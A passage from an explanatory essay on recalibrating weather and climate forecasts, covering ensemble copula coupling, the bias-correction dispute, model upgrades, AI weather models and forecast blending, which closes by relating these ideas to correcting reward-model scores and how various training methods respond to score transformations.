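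The limit applies to proper scores in general, including the CRPS, and not only to the Brier score. Bröcker (2008) derived the same three-part split for these scores in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*. Bröcker also showed that no function of a forecast can have higher resolution than the forecast itself, and that the recalibrated forecast has the best average score of all such functions.

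Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, rewrote the reliability term as the score of the original forecast minus the score of the recalibrated one, which is the whole gain that recalibration can offer. Siegert then applied this to the CRPS of ensemble forecasts of European summer temperature, made each spring from 1983 to 2009. After a constant warm bias of 0.64 °C was removed, the ensemble scored 0.138 °C, and ensemble MOS lowered that only to 0.136. A forecast based on the whole record of past summers scored 0.22, so the ensemble had real skill, but recalibration had almost nothing left to fix. Siegert fitted and tested the correction on the same 27 summers, which if anything overstates its benefit.

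*Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* points out that short records tend to make recalibration look better than it is. In the extreme case, every stated probability occurs only once, so the frequency of rain after each one is either 0 or 1. Replacing the forecasts with those frequencies gives a perfect score on the record but doesn't help predict tomorrow's weather. Grouping the forecasts more coarsely reduces this noise but can hide real differences between the cases in a group. Toth and colleagues add that recalibration relies on both the forecast system and the weather continuing to behave as they did in the record.

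### Corrections that use added information

All this applies to score-only corrections, whose only input is the model's own output, such as a chance of rain or a reward score. A correction that also uses another predictor can raise resolution because it can separate cases that the model scored the same.

Suppose the air is humid at dawn on half of the days when the first model gives a 90% chance of rain, and that it rains on 90% of those humid days and 50% of the others. A rule that uses dawn humidity can give 90% and 50%, where the score-only rule had to give 70% for both. If humidity makes no difference on days with other forecasts, resolution rises from 0.09 to 0.11 and the score improves from 0.15 to 0.13, which is still much worse than the second model's 0.08.

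The same goes for the 200 pairs of responses described earlier. Using the reward model's 70% for every pair gives a Brier score of 0.21. A rule that also uses length can assign 45% to half of the pairs and 95% to the rest, which lowers the score to about 0.15.

Traditional MOS equations, which use many predictors, are among these corrections that add information. What counts as added depends on what the rule already used, so an ensemble's spread is new information for a rule that previously used only the ensemble's mean.

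The extra input can be as simple as a location. Flowerdew (2014), in *Calibrating ensemble reliability whilst preserving spatial structure*, tested a correction scheme on two years of forecasts for Europe from three global ensembles. The scheme replaces each forecast probability with the frequency of the event after similar past forecasts. It removed most of the unreliability and generally maintained or improved resolution. Part of the improvement may come from fitting the rule separately around each grid point, which allows a stated 30% to become 20% in one region and 40% in another.

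Vannitsem and colleagues note that no statistical method can go beyond the information in its inputs. If a small error in the starting conditions puts a forecast storm on the wrong track, a regression can help only if one of its predictors shows that this has happened.

### Links between places, times and variables

A forecast can be calibrated at every place and still mislead someone whose decision depends on several places at once. Suppose a river floods when heavy rain falls on both of two valleys. In an ensemble of ten runs, the same two have heavy rain in both valleys, so the forecast chance of a flood is 20%. A service corrects the rainfall distribution for each valley separately, and each still shows a 20% chance of heavy rain. If the service then draws ten values from each distribution and pairs them at random, heavy rain will coincide in only about 4% of pairs, so the forecast chance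 of a flood falls to about 4% even though the forecast for each valley is as good as before.

One remedy is to describe all the links in a single statistical model, but a full weather forecast is too large for that. Schefzik, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting (2013), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling*, calculate that five weather variables on a grid of 500 by 500 boxes, at ten heights and 72 lead times, make 900 million quantities. Their method, ensemble copula coupling, borrows the links from the raw ensemble instead. (A copula is the part of a joint distribution that describes how quantities vary together, leaving aside how each one varies on its own.) The steps are:

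1. Correct the forecast distribution for each variable, place and lead time separately.
2. Draw as many values from each corrected distribution as there are runs in the ensemble.
3. Hand these values out to the runs in the order of the raw forecasts, so that the run with the highest raw value at a place also gets the highest corrected value there.

Suppose three runs forecast 14, 16 and 15 °C for Berlin and 12, 15 and 13 °C for Hamburg. The separate corrections give 15, 17 and 19 °C for Berlin and 11, 14 and 17 °C for Hamburg. The first run was the coldest in both cities, so it gets 15 and 11. The second was the warmest in both, so it gets 19 and 17. The third gets the middle values, 17 and 14.

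Schefzik and colleagues show the effect on a real forecast from ECMWF's 50-member ensemble. In the raw runs, temperatures in Berlin and Hamburg tended to be high together, and higher temperatures went with lower pressure. Correcting each quantity separately fixed its systematic errors but lost these relations. Reordering restored them without altering the corrected distributions, and it needs almost no computing beyond the corrections.

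Flowerdew's scheme also keeps the runs in order. To test the benefit, he corrected rainfall at single grid points and then averaged it over three-by-three blocks. These averages performed almost as well as a correction fitted directly to the blocks, and much better than averages from a version that ignored the spatial links.

The Schaake shuffle takes the links between stations from past observations rather than from the ensemble. A forecaster with 50 corrected values at each station picks 50 past dates, ranks the observations from those dates at each station, and arranges the corrected values in the same order. If one of the dates was the wettest of the 50 in both valleys, one member of the new ensemble gets the highest rainfall in both. Clark, Hay and Gangopadhyay, in *Use of a weather generator to disaggregate seasonal forecasts*, describe a reordering of this kind for river forecasts.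 It rebuilds the correlations between neighbouring stations and between variables such as rain and temperature.

Each source of links has its own weakness, according to Vannitsem and colleagues. The basic Schaake shuffle ignores today's weather. Two valleys may usually get rain together, but not when the wind is from the east. Past dates chosen without regard to the wind will suggest that they get rain together even in an east wind. Later versions therefore pick past dates that resemble the current forecast. Ensemble copula coupling follows today's forecast, but it also copies any mistakes the model makes about how places or variables are related, and it works less well when the raw runs have too little spread.

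Dry runs cause another problem for ensemble copula coupling. If 30 of 50 runs have no rain at some place, they tie for the lowest rank. If the corrected forecast has rain in 35 runs, 15 of the 30 dry ones must become wet, and the raw ensemble doesn't show which. Choosing at random at each place can produce unrealistic jumps between neighbouring points. Some methods break the ties and smooth the jumps, but they require further assumptions.

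Neither method changes the set of corrected values at any one place, so a score computed separately for each place cannot detect a bad reordering.

### The dispute over bias correction in climate research

A climate model runs freely for decades, so its weather on a simulated date is not a forecast for that date. Researchers cannot pair simulated days with observed ones to fit a MOS regression, so they compare long-term distributions instead. The simplest bias correction subtracts the average error. A more flexible one, quantile mapping, matches the two distributions value by value. If the wettest 5% of simulated days have more than 30 mm of rain and the wettest 5% of observed days more than 24 mm, a simulated 30 mm becomes 24 mm. Researchers then feed the corrected values into other models, such as models of river flow.

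By 2012 bias correction had become standard practice in studies of climate impacts. Ehret, Zehe and colleagues (2012), in *Should we apply bias correction to global and regional climate model data?*, argued that researchers often used it invalidly. They gave the example of a thermometer that always reads 3 °C too low. Adding 3 °C to every reading corrects it. But someone with only one comparison, a reading of 3 °C when the true temperature was 6 °C, could not tell whether to add 3 °C or double the reading. Both rules fit that comparison, but at a reading of 20 °C they give 23 °C and 40 °C. Researchers face the same problem when they apply a correction fitted to today's climate to a warmer one.

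They also object that correcting the model's variables separately after it runs can break the physical relations between them. In the model, temperature, humidity, rain and soil moisture influence one another, and the equations conserve water and energy. A method that compares rainfall place by place will also treat a rain band in the wrong position as too much rain in one place and too little in another.

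The corrections can be very large. With one regional climate model, simulated floods at a gauge on the river Ruhr in Germany had biases averaging 168% of the observed size. Correcting the rain and temperature changed the simulated floods by 23% to 181% of the observed size. Ehret and colleagues also cite a test on 134 parts of the Rhine basin. On data outside the fitting period, the correction worked well for temperature but made simulated rainfall less accurate than it was without correction.

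Ehret and colleagues concluded that bias correction "hides rather than reduces uncertainty". It narrows the range of simulations by bringing them closer to past observations, but gives no physical reason to trust them more. They asked why, if the practice was sound, researchers didn't just correct the simulated river flow at the end of the chain of models. The justification would be the same, but they doubted that hydrologists would accept such a correction. They proposed publishing results with and without bias correction in the short term, and building finer-scale models in the long term.

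Both referees accepted many of the problems but thought the conclusion was too strong. Maraun (2012), in *Interactive comment on "HESS Opinions"*, called the view "fundamentalistic". Maraun pointed out that climate models are not pure physics either, since they use simplified formulas for processes too small for their grids. Maraun also objected that Ehret and colleagues rejected a whole set of methods because of a list of assumptions, many of which did not apply to every method.

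Ehret and colleagues had suggested averaging several climate models to get around the biases. The other referee, Stéphane Vannitsem, replied that such averages also upset the balance between variables and are smoother than anything a model or nature would produce. His comments appear with the replies in *Author's response to reviewers and guest comments*.

Ehret and colleagues conceded that post-processing is not wrong in itself, added a passage on when it is justified, and discussed the limits of multi-model averages. They did not change their position on the list of assumptions, arguing that a single unjustifiable assumption, such as a bias that stays constant as the climate changes, may be enough to make a correction questionable. They also argued that it is prudent to avoid current practice because its benefits can be measured but its dangers can only be guessed.

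That last argument is weaker than it seems, because leaving the data uncorrected also has dangers, some of them known to be large, as the floods on the Ruhr show. The point about assumptions is stronger, and Maraun later gave detailed examples of it.

### How a correction can reverse a climate signal

Maraun, Shepherd and colleagues (2017), in *Towards process-informed bias correction of climate change simulations*, examined a climate model that puts North Atlantic winter storms too far south. Its band of heaviest winter rain in western Europe is about 20 degrees of latitude out of place. As the climate warms, the model moves the storms and their rain north. When Maraun and colleagues corrected the average rainfall to match today's observations everywhere and applied the same correction to the simulated future, the corrected rainfall shifted south instead.

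Made-up figures for three latitude bands show how this can happen. The correction multiplies the model's rainfall in each band by the ratio of today's observed rainfall to today's simulated rainfall.

| Winter rainfall (mm per day) | South | Middle | North |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed today | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Model today | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Model future | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Corrected future | 1.9 | 7.5 | 6 |

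In the model, the heaviest rain moves north, from the southern band to the middle one, but observations show that today's heaviest rain is already in the northern band. Applying the model's large increase in the middle band to the observations therefore moves the peak south. The corrected output matches today's climate perfectly and preserves the simulated percentage change in every band, but the result is implausible because those changes come from storms that the model puts in the wrong place. With a model that placed the storms more accurately, Maraun and colleagues found that the northward shift remained after correction.

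Maraun and colleagues also consider spring temperatures in California's Sierra Nevada. A global model's grid is too coarse for the mountains, but quantile mapping can give each location its correct present temperature. Melting snow exposes darker ground that absorbs more sunlight, so a finer regional model shows extra warming at high elevations, which the global model lacks. A correction that preserves the global model's trend keeps its unrealistically even warming. Ordinary quantile mapping changes the trend, but not in a way that reflects the loss of snow. Maraun and colleagues consider both corrected versions highly implausible, though they don't claim that the regional model is right in detail.

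### Why cross-validation fails to expose a senseless correction

The usual safeguard is to fit a correction on one period and test it on another. To test this safeguard, Maraun and colleagues used quantile mapping to "correct" daily temperatures over the Southern Ocean to match winter rainfall in central Europe. The result looked reasonable in the test period for both average and high rainfall.

Maraun and Widmann (2018), in *Cross-validation of bias-corrected climate simulations is misleading*, explain this with a few lines of algebra. Let x₁ and x₂ be the simulated averages in the fitting and test periods, and y₁ and y₂ the observed ones. The estimated bias is x₁ − y₁. Subtracting it from x₂ and comparing the result with y₂ leaves an error of

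x₂ − (x₁ − y₁) − y₂ = (x₂ − x₁) − (y₂ − y₁).

The remaining error is the simulated change minus the observed change. If both averages change by about the same amount, the correction passes the test, even if x and y are unrelated. Over a few decades, much of the difference between simulated and observed changes comes from natural variability, so the result depends largely on chance.

Maraun and Widmann found that both sensible and senseless corrections of summer rainfall can pass or fail a test on later data. They fitted each correction on 1956–1980 and tested it on 1981–2005. They judged the correction sensible for two places in Norway, because large weather systems that the model simulates well bring most of the rain there. It passed in Børgefjell but failed around Bodø, further north, because observed rainfall had decreased, probably by chance, while simulated rainfall had increased. They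 also tried two senseless corrections. One turned simulated rain in the Maputo area of Mozambique into rain on the Norwegian–Finnish border, and it passed. The other turned simulated rain at Belém in the Amazon delta into rain in northern Portugal, and it failed.

Swapping the two periods and repeating the test doesn't help. The error in the average keeps its size but changes sign, so the two results cancel to zero whether or not the correction makes sense.

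Cross-validation does work for weather forecasts, because forecast and observation belong to the same date. We can check whether the days with wetter forecasts were wetter, and Southern Ocean temperatures would fail that check. For climate simulations, Maraun and colleagues recommend testing properties that the correction was not fitted to. In one of their examples, a model simulates El Niño (a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific) reasonably well but misses the heavy rain that it brings to Peru. Quantile mapping gives Peru the right number of very wet days, but they do not cluster in El Niño years. The fault is easy to see in a plot of the corrected series against the observations.

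### The case for correcting anyway

Flood planners need figures now, and uncorrected ones can be badly wrong. Maraun's referee comment describes a model whose mountains are too smooth, which makes spring too cold in a mountain catchment. Rain so falls as snow in the model, and the calculated river flow is far too low. Correcting the temperature slightly upsets the model's water budget, but Maraun doubted that a hydrologist planning flood protection would care. Whether the benefit of correction outweighs the harm depends on the variable, the region and the use.

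Vannitsem thought it unrealistic to wait for models that need no correction, because users demand more as models improve. Once a model can represent individual cities, people will want forecasts of flooding and pollution within them. Even Ehret and colleagues acknowledge that correction is practical, since users of climate data can apply it themselves to the variable they need, with few resources and without fully understanding the model.

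Maraun and colleagues accept bias correction only if the model already represents the processes that matter for the question. For example, climate models often simulate too many days with very light rain, a fault called the drizzle effect. Quantile mapping turns the least wet of these into dry days, which makes dry spells of up to about 20 days more realistic. Longer droughts can depend on high-pressure systems that stay in place for weeks, and in many models these systems move on too soon. Turning a few drizzly days into dry ones does not correct that, and it can join separate dry spells into one that is too long.

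For cases like these, Maraun and colleagues suggest choosing climate models by how well they simulate the relevant processes, and designing corrections around those processes. If a model overheats in summer because its soil dries out too much, the correction can depend on the simulated soil moisture as well as on the temperature. For mountain warming, researchers can run a fine-scale regional model on a few global simulations, learn how the warming varies with elevation, and apply that pattern to the other simulations. Both are added-information corrections, and the second requires building and running a better model first.

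## Post-processing and better models in the forecasting record

Weather services have improved their models while also correcting the output, so it is hard to tell from the published forecasts how much each has contributed. Researchers can separate the two by applying one type of correction to each year's old raw forecasts and checking whether it helps less as the model improves.

### Twelve years of raw and corrected forecasts

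In *Trends in the predictive performance of raw ensemble weather forecasts*, Hemri, Scheuerer and colleagues (2014) corrected ECMWF's ensemble forecasts of temperature, daily rainfall and wind speed from January 2002 to March 2014. They used ensemble model output statistics, fitted separately for each variable and weather station. The raw forecasts improved over those years as ECMWF developed its model, but the gap in skill between raw and corrected forecasts stayed almost constant. The researchers had expected it to narrow.

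*Calibration of ECMWF forecasts* (Richardson, Hemri and colleagues, 2015) gives figures for the same period and adds cloud cover. It uses about 4,000 stations for temperature and wind and about 3,000 for rain and cloud. In Europe, a corrected temperature forecast for six days ahead had about the same CRPS as a raw forecast for four days ahead, a gain of two days. The gain was also about two days for cloud, more for wind, and at least one day for rain.

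ECMWF's forecasting system typically gains one day of lead time per decade from better models and better use of observations, so Richardson and colleagues equate the correction with 10 to 20 years of development. This slightly overstates the correction's value, because the one-day figure is for broad atmospheric patterns, while the correction is for individual stations. A station in a valley may be colder at night than the average for its grid box, and even an excellent model on the same grid would miss that.

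The correction reduced the CRPS of five-day temperature forecasts by about the same percentage in 2014 as in 2004. For wind, the median reduction stayed around 10–15%, though the largest fell from as much as 60% in 2008–2010 to about 35%.

Suppose that the raw CRPS falls from 2.0 to 1.6 °C over ten years and that the correction always removes 15%. The corrected score then falls from 1.7 to 1.36 °C. If the upgrades had only removed errors that the correction was already removing, the corrected score would have stayed at 1.7 °C. In a conference summary with the same title as their paper, Hemri, Scheuerer and colleagues (2015) suggest from the real data that model upgrades were raising potential skill, meaning the skill a forecast can have once it is calibrated. Potential skill depends on resolution, which recalibration cannot increase.

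Glahn, who helped to invent MOS, also gives most of the credit to the models. In *MOS Uncertainty Estimates in an Ensemble Framework* (2009), he, Peroutka and colleagues write that the improvement in forecasts more than a few hours ahead "has come predominantly from better numerical models", and that forecasts for five or seven days ahead came about when the models began to show some skill at that range. This is a remark in their introduction, not a measurement, but they had little reason to play down post-processing, which was their own work. The remark also fits the way MOS falls back on the seasonal normal when a model has no skill.

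### How an upgrade can spoil a correction

Suppose a model forecasts nights 1 °C too cold, and a fitted correction adds 1 °C. An upgrade then improves the model's clouds and removes the cold bias. On a night when the temperature falls to 5 °C, the new model correctly forecasts 5 °C, but the old correction raises this to 6 °C. The published forecast is now 1 °C too warm, even though the model has improved.

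An upgrade can also make the spread correction inaccurate. In the earlier ensemble MOS example, the forecast variance was 2 + 1.5S², where S² is the ensemble variance, so S² = 1 gives 3.5. If an upgrade makes the ensemble more realistic by doubling its variance, the old formula gives 5, which is too large if the actual errors are no larger than before.

Richardson and colleagues noticed periods when the correction worsened rain and cloud forecasts more often than usual. They suspected that upgrades that substantially changed the model's physics were the cause, but did not confirm this. NOAA lists model changes among the limitations of MOS because they require new equations fitted to a new sample. According to its undated page, the weather service produces MOS forecasts from the Global Forecast System (GFS), the ensemble version of the GFS, and a regional model for North America.

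Developers often have to work with an archive that spans several model versions. Glahn and colleagues fitted equations to two winters of American ensemble forecasts and tested them on a third, 2006/07. Between the fitting and test periods, the method of setting the starting conditions changed. The ensemble also grew from 11 members to 15, so they used only the first 11. Even so, the corrected forecasts were reliable and more accurate than the raw ensemble.

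Some error patterns persist after a model upgrade. In *A Machine Learning Outlook*, Agrawal, Carver and colleagues (2023) trained a small neural network to correct GFS forecasts from 2019 and 2020, which came from two versions of the model. They tested it on forecasts from 2021, when a third version ran from March onwards. For forecasts up to seven days ahead, the network reduced the root-mean-square error by about 12% for temperature and 14% for wind at roughly 1.5 km, and by about 7% for surface pressure. One of its inputs was a weighted average of recent errors, which may have helped it adjust to the new version.

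Part of this gain may have come from blurring. In a five-day forecast of Storm Darcy in February 2021, the network reduced the error in the total moisture above each point by 0.28 kg per square metre, while just blurring the original map reduced it by 0.1. When a forecast puts a sharp band of moisture slightly out of place, the mistake counts twice, once where the band should be and once where the forecast put it. Blurring the band lowers the squared error but makes the map look less like real weather.

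### Reforecasts, sliding windows and version indicators

The most thorough remedy is to run the new model on past dates. Vannitsem and colleagues call these reforecasts the ideal solution because every forecast in the archive then comes from the current model. A long archive also includes more heatwaves, storms and other rare events than a year or two of recent forecasts.

The drawback of rerunning a model on past dates is the computing it takes. At the time of Richardson and colleagues' study, ECMWF reran a five-member ensemble once a week for the same date in each of the previous 20 years, which makes 100 extra runs a week. It was about to move to 11 members twice a week, or 440 runs if the period stayed at 20 years. The same computers could instead run the live model on a finer grid. That also takes much more computing, since halving the grid spacing in both horizontal directions gives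 four times as many boxes and usually requires about twice as many time steps. Vannitsem and colleagues say that a forecasting service has to weigh the skill it gains from extra training data against the model improvements it gives up.

For European temperatures in the winter of 2013/14, Richardson and colleagues found no significant difference at any lead time between a correction fitted to reforecasts and one fitted to recent live forecasts. Combining the two didn't help significantly either. But the reforecasts had only five members, too few to estimate the ensemble's spread well, so the result is weak evidence of what a larger set could do.

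The alternative in that test was a sliding window, in which the service keeps refitting the correction to the most recent forecasts. It needs no extra model runs, and the old version eventually drops out of the window, though this takes longer with a longer window. For the model whose cold bias of 1 °C disappeared, a correction equal to the average error over the past 40 days would add an unnecessary 0.75 °C ten days after the upgrade, because 30 of the 40 days would still come from the old version. With a 720-day window, it would still be adding about half a degree after a year.

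But a short window has too few cases to estimate the coefficients reliably. In tests on European stations, Richardson and colleagues got the best results with two years for temperature, one year for wind and about five years for rain and cloud. Almost all windows that long include upgrades. This suggests that an upgrade usually changes the errors less than in the example, or at least that the extra data help more than the upgrades hurt.

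A version indicator allows developers to keep the old data and still allow for the upgrade. It is an added predictor that equals 0 for forecasts from the old version and 1 for those from the new one. In the example, the fitted equation would become

corrected temperature = model temperature + 1 − v,

where v is the indicator. The new forecasts determine the coefficient of v, and the whole archive still contributes to the other coefficients. The equation does need some forecasts from the new version before it can estimate the shift, and a single indicator moves every forecast by the same amount. If the upgrade affected only cloudy nights, the equation would need another term that combines the indicator with cloud cover. Vannitsem and colleagues also mention a cheaper substitute for full reforecasts, which uses a linearized version of the model to estimate how the upgrade would have changed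 the old forecasts.

AI weather models could produce reforecasts much faster and with far less energy. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) reports that ECMWF's AI ensemble produces forecasts ten times faster than its physical one and uses about a thousandth of the energy. But an AI model may do unusually well on the years it was trained on, and a correction fitted to reforecasts of those years would then be too small for live forecasts. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (Nath, Sow and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models mainly on years after their training data for a similar reason. AI models also still get upgraded. ECMWF upgraded both its physical model and its AI ensemble on 12 May 2026.

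### Corrections inside a running model

All the corrections so far act on a finished forecast. It is also possible to correct the model while it runs. If M stands for the calculation that takes the model from one state x to the next, and c for the correction, the two approaches are

output correction: x₁ = M(x₀), x₂ = M(x₁), …, published forecast = xₙ + c;

internal correction: x₁ = M(x₀) + c, x₂ = M(x₁) + c, ….

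In the second case, the corrected state is the input for the next step. The value of c generally differs between the two cases, and it can vary with the state, for example when a neural network learns to predict the error the model's physics makes in one step.

The difference matters when an error has consequences later in the run. Suppose a model is a degree too cold on a day close to freezing, so it produces snow where rain should fall. The snow stays on the ground, reflects sunlight and makes the next few days too cold. An output correction can raise the published temperatures, but the snow remains in the model, along with its effects on wind, cloud and moisture. An internal correction applied before the snow falls could prevent both the snow and these effects.

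Mistakes in an internal correction also carry forward. If existing errors in a model grow by 20% at each step, for example, a correction that is too large by 0.05 °C per step produces an error of about 1.3 °C after ten steps. The correction also moves the model into states it would not otherwise have reached, where a rule learned from the uncorrected model may no longer fit.

Bias can also build up between runs because, as the first section explained, each new forecast starts from a combination of observations and a recent forecast. Suppose the starting point is the simple average of the two, the observations are perfect, and the model cools by 1 °C too much during each run. The errors eventually settle so that each run starts 1 °C too cold and ends 2 °C too cold, and averaging with the observations halves the error to 1 °C for the next run. Adding 2 °C to the published forecast corrects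 it, but the next run still starts too cold. If the service instead adds 1 °C to each forecast before averaging, the next run starts at the correct temperature. It still ends 1 °C too cold, so the published forecast needs the same 1 °C correction.

The same correction can act on the output or on the system, depending on where the result is used, as with the length deduction for reward scores. Agrawal and colleagues corrected finished GFS forecasts, but they also aimed to feed the corrected forecasts into the systems that prepare starting conditions.

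Nath and colleagues describe another form of internal correction now being developed. As a physical model runs, an extra term in its equations keeps pulling its large-scale weather patterns towards an AI forecast. The physical model still computes the smaller features.

### Whether AI models still need correction

Post-processing improves AI weather models, even though training on decades of past weather might be expected to remove most of their systematic errors. Trotta, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts*, ran forecasts from ECMWF's single-run AI model through the Australian weather service's existing correction system without changing any settings. They tested temperature, wind and dew point (a measure of humidity) at 569 stations between April and July 2024. The AI model improved about as much as ECMWF's physical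 models, and in some cases by more than a day of lead time.

Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026) found the same for British temperatures in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*. They applied ensemble MOS to ECMWF's AI ensemble and to a physical ensemble from the Met Office, the British weather service. They fitted the corrections to one month of data and tested them on the next three months.

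AI weather models have an advantage in some raw comparisons with physical models because developers often train them to minimize squared error, and benchmarks often rank models by that measure. Physical models do not directly minimize it. Weather services also correct physical forecasts before publishing them, so a comparison with raw physical output isn't very realistic. Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, address both problems by applying the same isotonic method, EasyUQ, to every model and then comparing the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which they call the potential CRPS.

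Because the isotonic fit uses only the order of a model's forecasts, applying any strictly increasing function to them leaves the potential CRPS unchanged. In a simulation, Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues compared four forecasts that contained the same information on different scales. The forecasts had root-mean-square errors ranging from 7.58 to 12.46, but all four had a potential CRPS of 3.52.

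They then applied the measure to real forecasts from 2020 of pressure, temperature and wind, one to ten days ahead. Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat ECMWF's high-resolution physical model on all three variables at every lead time. Huawei's Pangu-Weather generally beat the physical model on pressure and wind but was worse on temperature. So calibration alone does not explain GraphCast's lead, at least for single-run forecasts.

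Kocsis and Baran show more directly how correction can change a comparison, because they scored the same ensembles before and after it. They used wind forecasts for more than 9,000 stations worldwide from September to November 2025. Before correction, ECMWF's AI ensemble had a CRPS about 4% worse than the physical ensemble's at all lead times, and both were worse than a simple baseline made from the station's 50 most recent observations. Ensemble MOS, a simple correction, removed most of the gap between the two ensembles and made both better than the baseline up to day 11. The physical ensemble was still significantly better up to day 4 and on day 15, while the AI ensemble was slightly but not significantly better from day 5 to day 12. The test lasted only 79 days, and the physical model also had a much finer grid, about 9 km against 30 km.

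AI models still forecast African rainfall better overall than a physical model after both received the same correction. Nath and colleagues applied the isotonic method to GraphCast, two AI ensembles from Google DeepMind, and ECMWF's physical ensemble. They first reduced each ensemble to its mean, which discards any useful information in the ensemble's spread. The AI models were more accurate in wet regions, while the physical model did better in dry, high areas, where its finer grid represents the mountains better. The AI models' median advantage was about 5%, but that figure covers only places where the difference was statistically significant, so the advantage at a typical place is probably smaller.

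Post-processing also narrowed the gap between AI designs. GraphCast produces only one forecast at a time, but after calibration it scored about as well overall as one of the AI ensembles. The ensemble still scored better at longer lead times.

### Combining AI and physical models

A weather service does not have to choose one model. It can average the probabilities from several, a method known as blending, which the US National Weather Service also uses in its National Blend of Models. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues give a formula for the gain. For two models with weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to one,

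CRPS of blend = w₁ × CRPS₁ + w₂ × CRPS₂ − w₁w₂C,

where C measures how much the two forecast distributions differ. If they are identical, C is zero and the blend gains nothing. The more they differ, the further the blend's score falls below the weighted average of the two.

Sop Nkuiate and colleagues blended ECMWF's AI ensemble with the Met Office's fine-scale ensemble for the UK, giving 80% of the weight to whichever was more accurate at that lead time. The blend beat both models at every lead time from one to five days, even when the AI ensemble was clearly the weaker of the two. Resolution also improved, because the second model supplied added information. (They chose which model got the larger weight from scores in the test period, which slightly favours the blend.)

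Blending the Met Office ensemble with ECMWF's physical ensemble worked almost as well as blending it with ECMWF's AI ensemble, so the gain did not depend on including an AI model. Both blends were better than a blend of ECMWF's two ensembles at almost all lead times. At two days ahead, differences between the forecasts reduced the CRPS by about 12% when the Met Office ensemble was paired with the AI one, and by about 9% when both ensembles came from ECMWF. The Met Office ensemble was also the most accurate of the three at that range, which accounts for much of its value in a blend. ECMWF used its physical model to make ERA5, the data its AI model learned from, so it is not surprising that the two make similar errors.

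Blending calibrated forecasts can produce a miscalibrated one. Suppose it rains on half of all days and two calibrated models both give a 70% chance of rain today. If their errors are independent on wet days and on dry days, the two forecasts together imply a chance of about 84%, because each adds evidence to the other, but their average is still 70%. In a separate test with equal weights, Sop Nkuiate and colleagues found that correcting the models before blending improved the result, and correcting the blend afterwards improved it again, especially at short lead times.

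## Which changes to a reward leave the policy unchanged

Whether correcting a reward score changes the policy, and by how much, depends on when the developer makes the correction and how the optimiser uses the scores.

### Corrections after the policy is frozen

Once the policy's weights are frozen, rescaling or even reversing the reward scores doesn't change the probability the policy gives each response. This assumes that nothing else uses the scores to pick responses, as best-of-N sampling does.

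Correcting the scores can also change which policy developers release. They usually save copies of a policy during training, called checkpoints, and compare them afterwards. In the earlier example, the reward model gives the short answer 2 and the padded long one 3. If one checkpoint writes the long answer 30% of the time and another writes it 88% of the time, their average scores are 2.3 and 2.88, so the wordier checkpoint looks better. Taking two points off long answers changes the averages to 1.7 and 1.12, which reverses the choice. Users will then get shorter answers, although neither checkpoint has changed.

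Corrections to human forecasts have the same limit. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked about 169,000 forecasts that the Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, published for 42 places over 14 months. Its same-day forecasts were well calibrated between 40% and 90%, but its low forecasts were much too high. It gave a 20% same-day chance of rain 4,930 times, and it rained only 5.5% of the time. A builder who stops work whenever the chance of rain is 15% or more would have stopped on all of those days. Anyone who knows the record can correct the forecast by reading 20% as 5.5%.

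That correction helps the builder but doesn't remove the cause of the Channel's overstated chance of rain. Curry (2012), in *The weatherman is not a moron*, quotes an article in which the statistician Nate Silver attributes the overstatement to the audience. People don't mind when forecast rain doesn't come, but they blame the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the Channel, told Silver that with unbiased forecasts "we'd probably be in trouble". A reader's comment at Econlib (2014) quotes a passage from Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* in which he calls the overstatement deliberate and attributes it to economic incentives.

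Bickel and Kim, who worked with Rose to understand the Channel's procedures, suspected the software instead. The Channel's forecasters edited the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than the percentages themselves. A program then made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that would fit the new description. Any chance of rain up to 29% counted as dry, so the program seemed to treat all such chances as nearly equivalent. Both explanations may be partly right. A user who privately corrects the forecasts changes neither the audience's complaints nor the editing software.

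The Channel's avoidance of 50% was more clearly deliberate. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) reports that the Channel thought users would take a 50% chance as a sign that it didn't know whether it would rain. It rained in only about 22% of the forecast periods, so 50% would have been a strong statement. Bickel and Kim had described the gap at 50% in 2008, and the 2011 study still found it in forecasts from November 2008 to October 2010. According to the study, users could now calibrate the forecasts themselves with the published results, though few would know how.

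Such a correction goes out of date if the forecaster changes. In the first study, the Channel's next-day warm-season forecasts were 6.4 percentage points too high on average. In the second, which covered later years and many more places, they were only 0.6 points too high. *TWC Southeast*, a data sheet from the second study, shows that rain followed 17% of the Channel's 20% forecasts in the American Southeast, with lead times of one to nine days combined. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 5.5% for same-day forecasts, but a builder who still read 20% as 5.5% would probably have been rained on much more often than expected.

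### How each method uses the scores

If the developer corrects the scores before training or selection, the effect depends on the method. A monotone transformation changes the scale but keeps the scores in the same order, without creating ties. A positive affine transformation is a special case that multiplies every score by a positive constant and adds another constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Squaring positive scores is monotone but not affine, because it stretches the gaps between high scores more than those between low ones.

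| Method | What the result depends on | Changes that leave it the same | Changes that can alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | The order of the scores for a prompt | Any monotone transformation, even a different one for each prompt | Reordering responses or creating ties |
| Training on pairs made from the best and worst responses | Which responses have the highest and lowest scores | Any monotone transformation, even a different one for each prompt | Putting another response at the top or bottom |
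| Maximising average reward | Averages of the total reward | A positive affine transformation of the total | Squaring and other non-affine transformations |
| Maximising average reward with a KL penalty | The gaps between scores for a prompt, divided by β | Adding a constant to all scores for a prompt | Rescaling, which acts like a change in β, and non-affine transformations |
| Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) | How many standard deviations each score is from its group's average | A positive affine transformation, even a different one for each prompt | Non-affine transformations |

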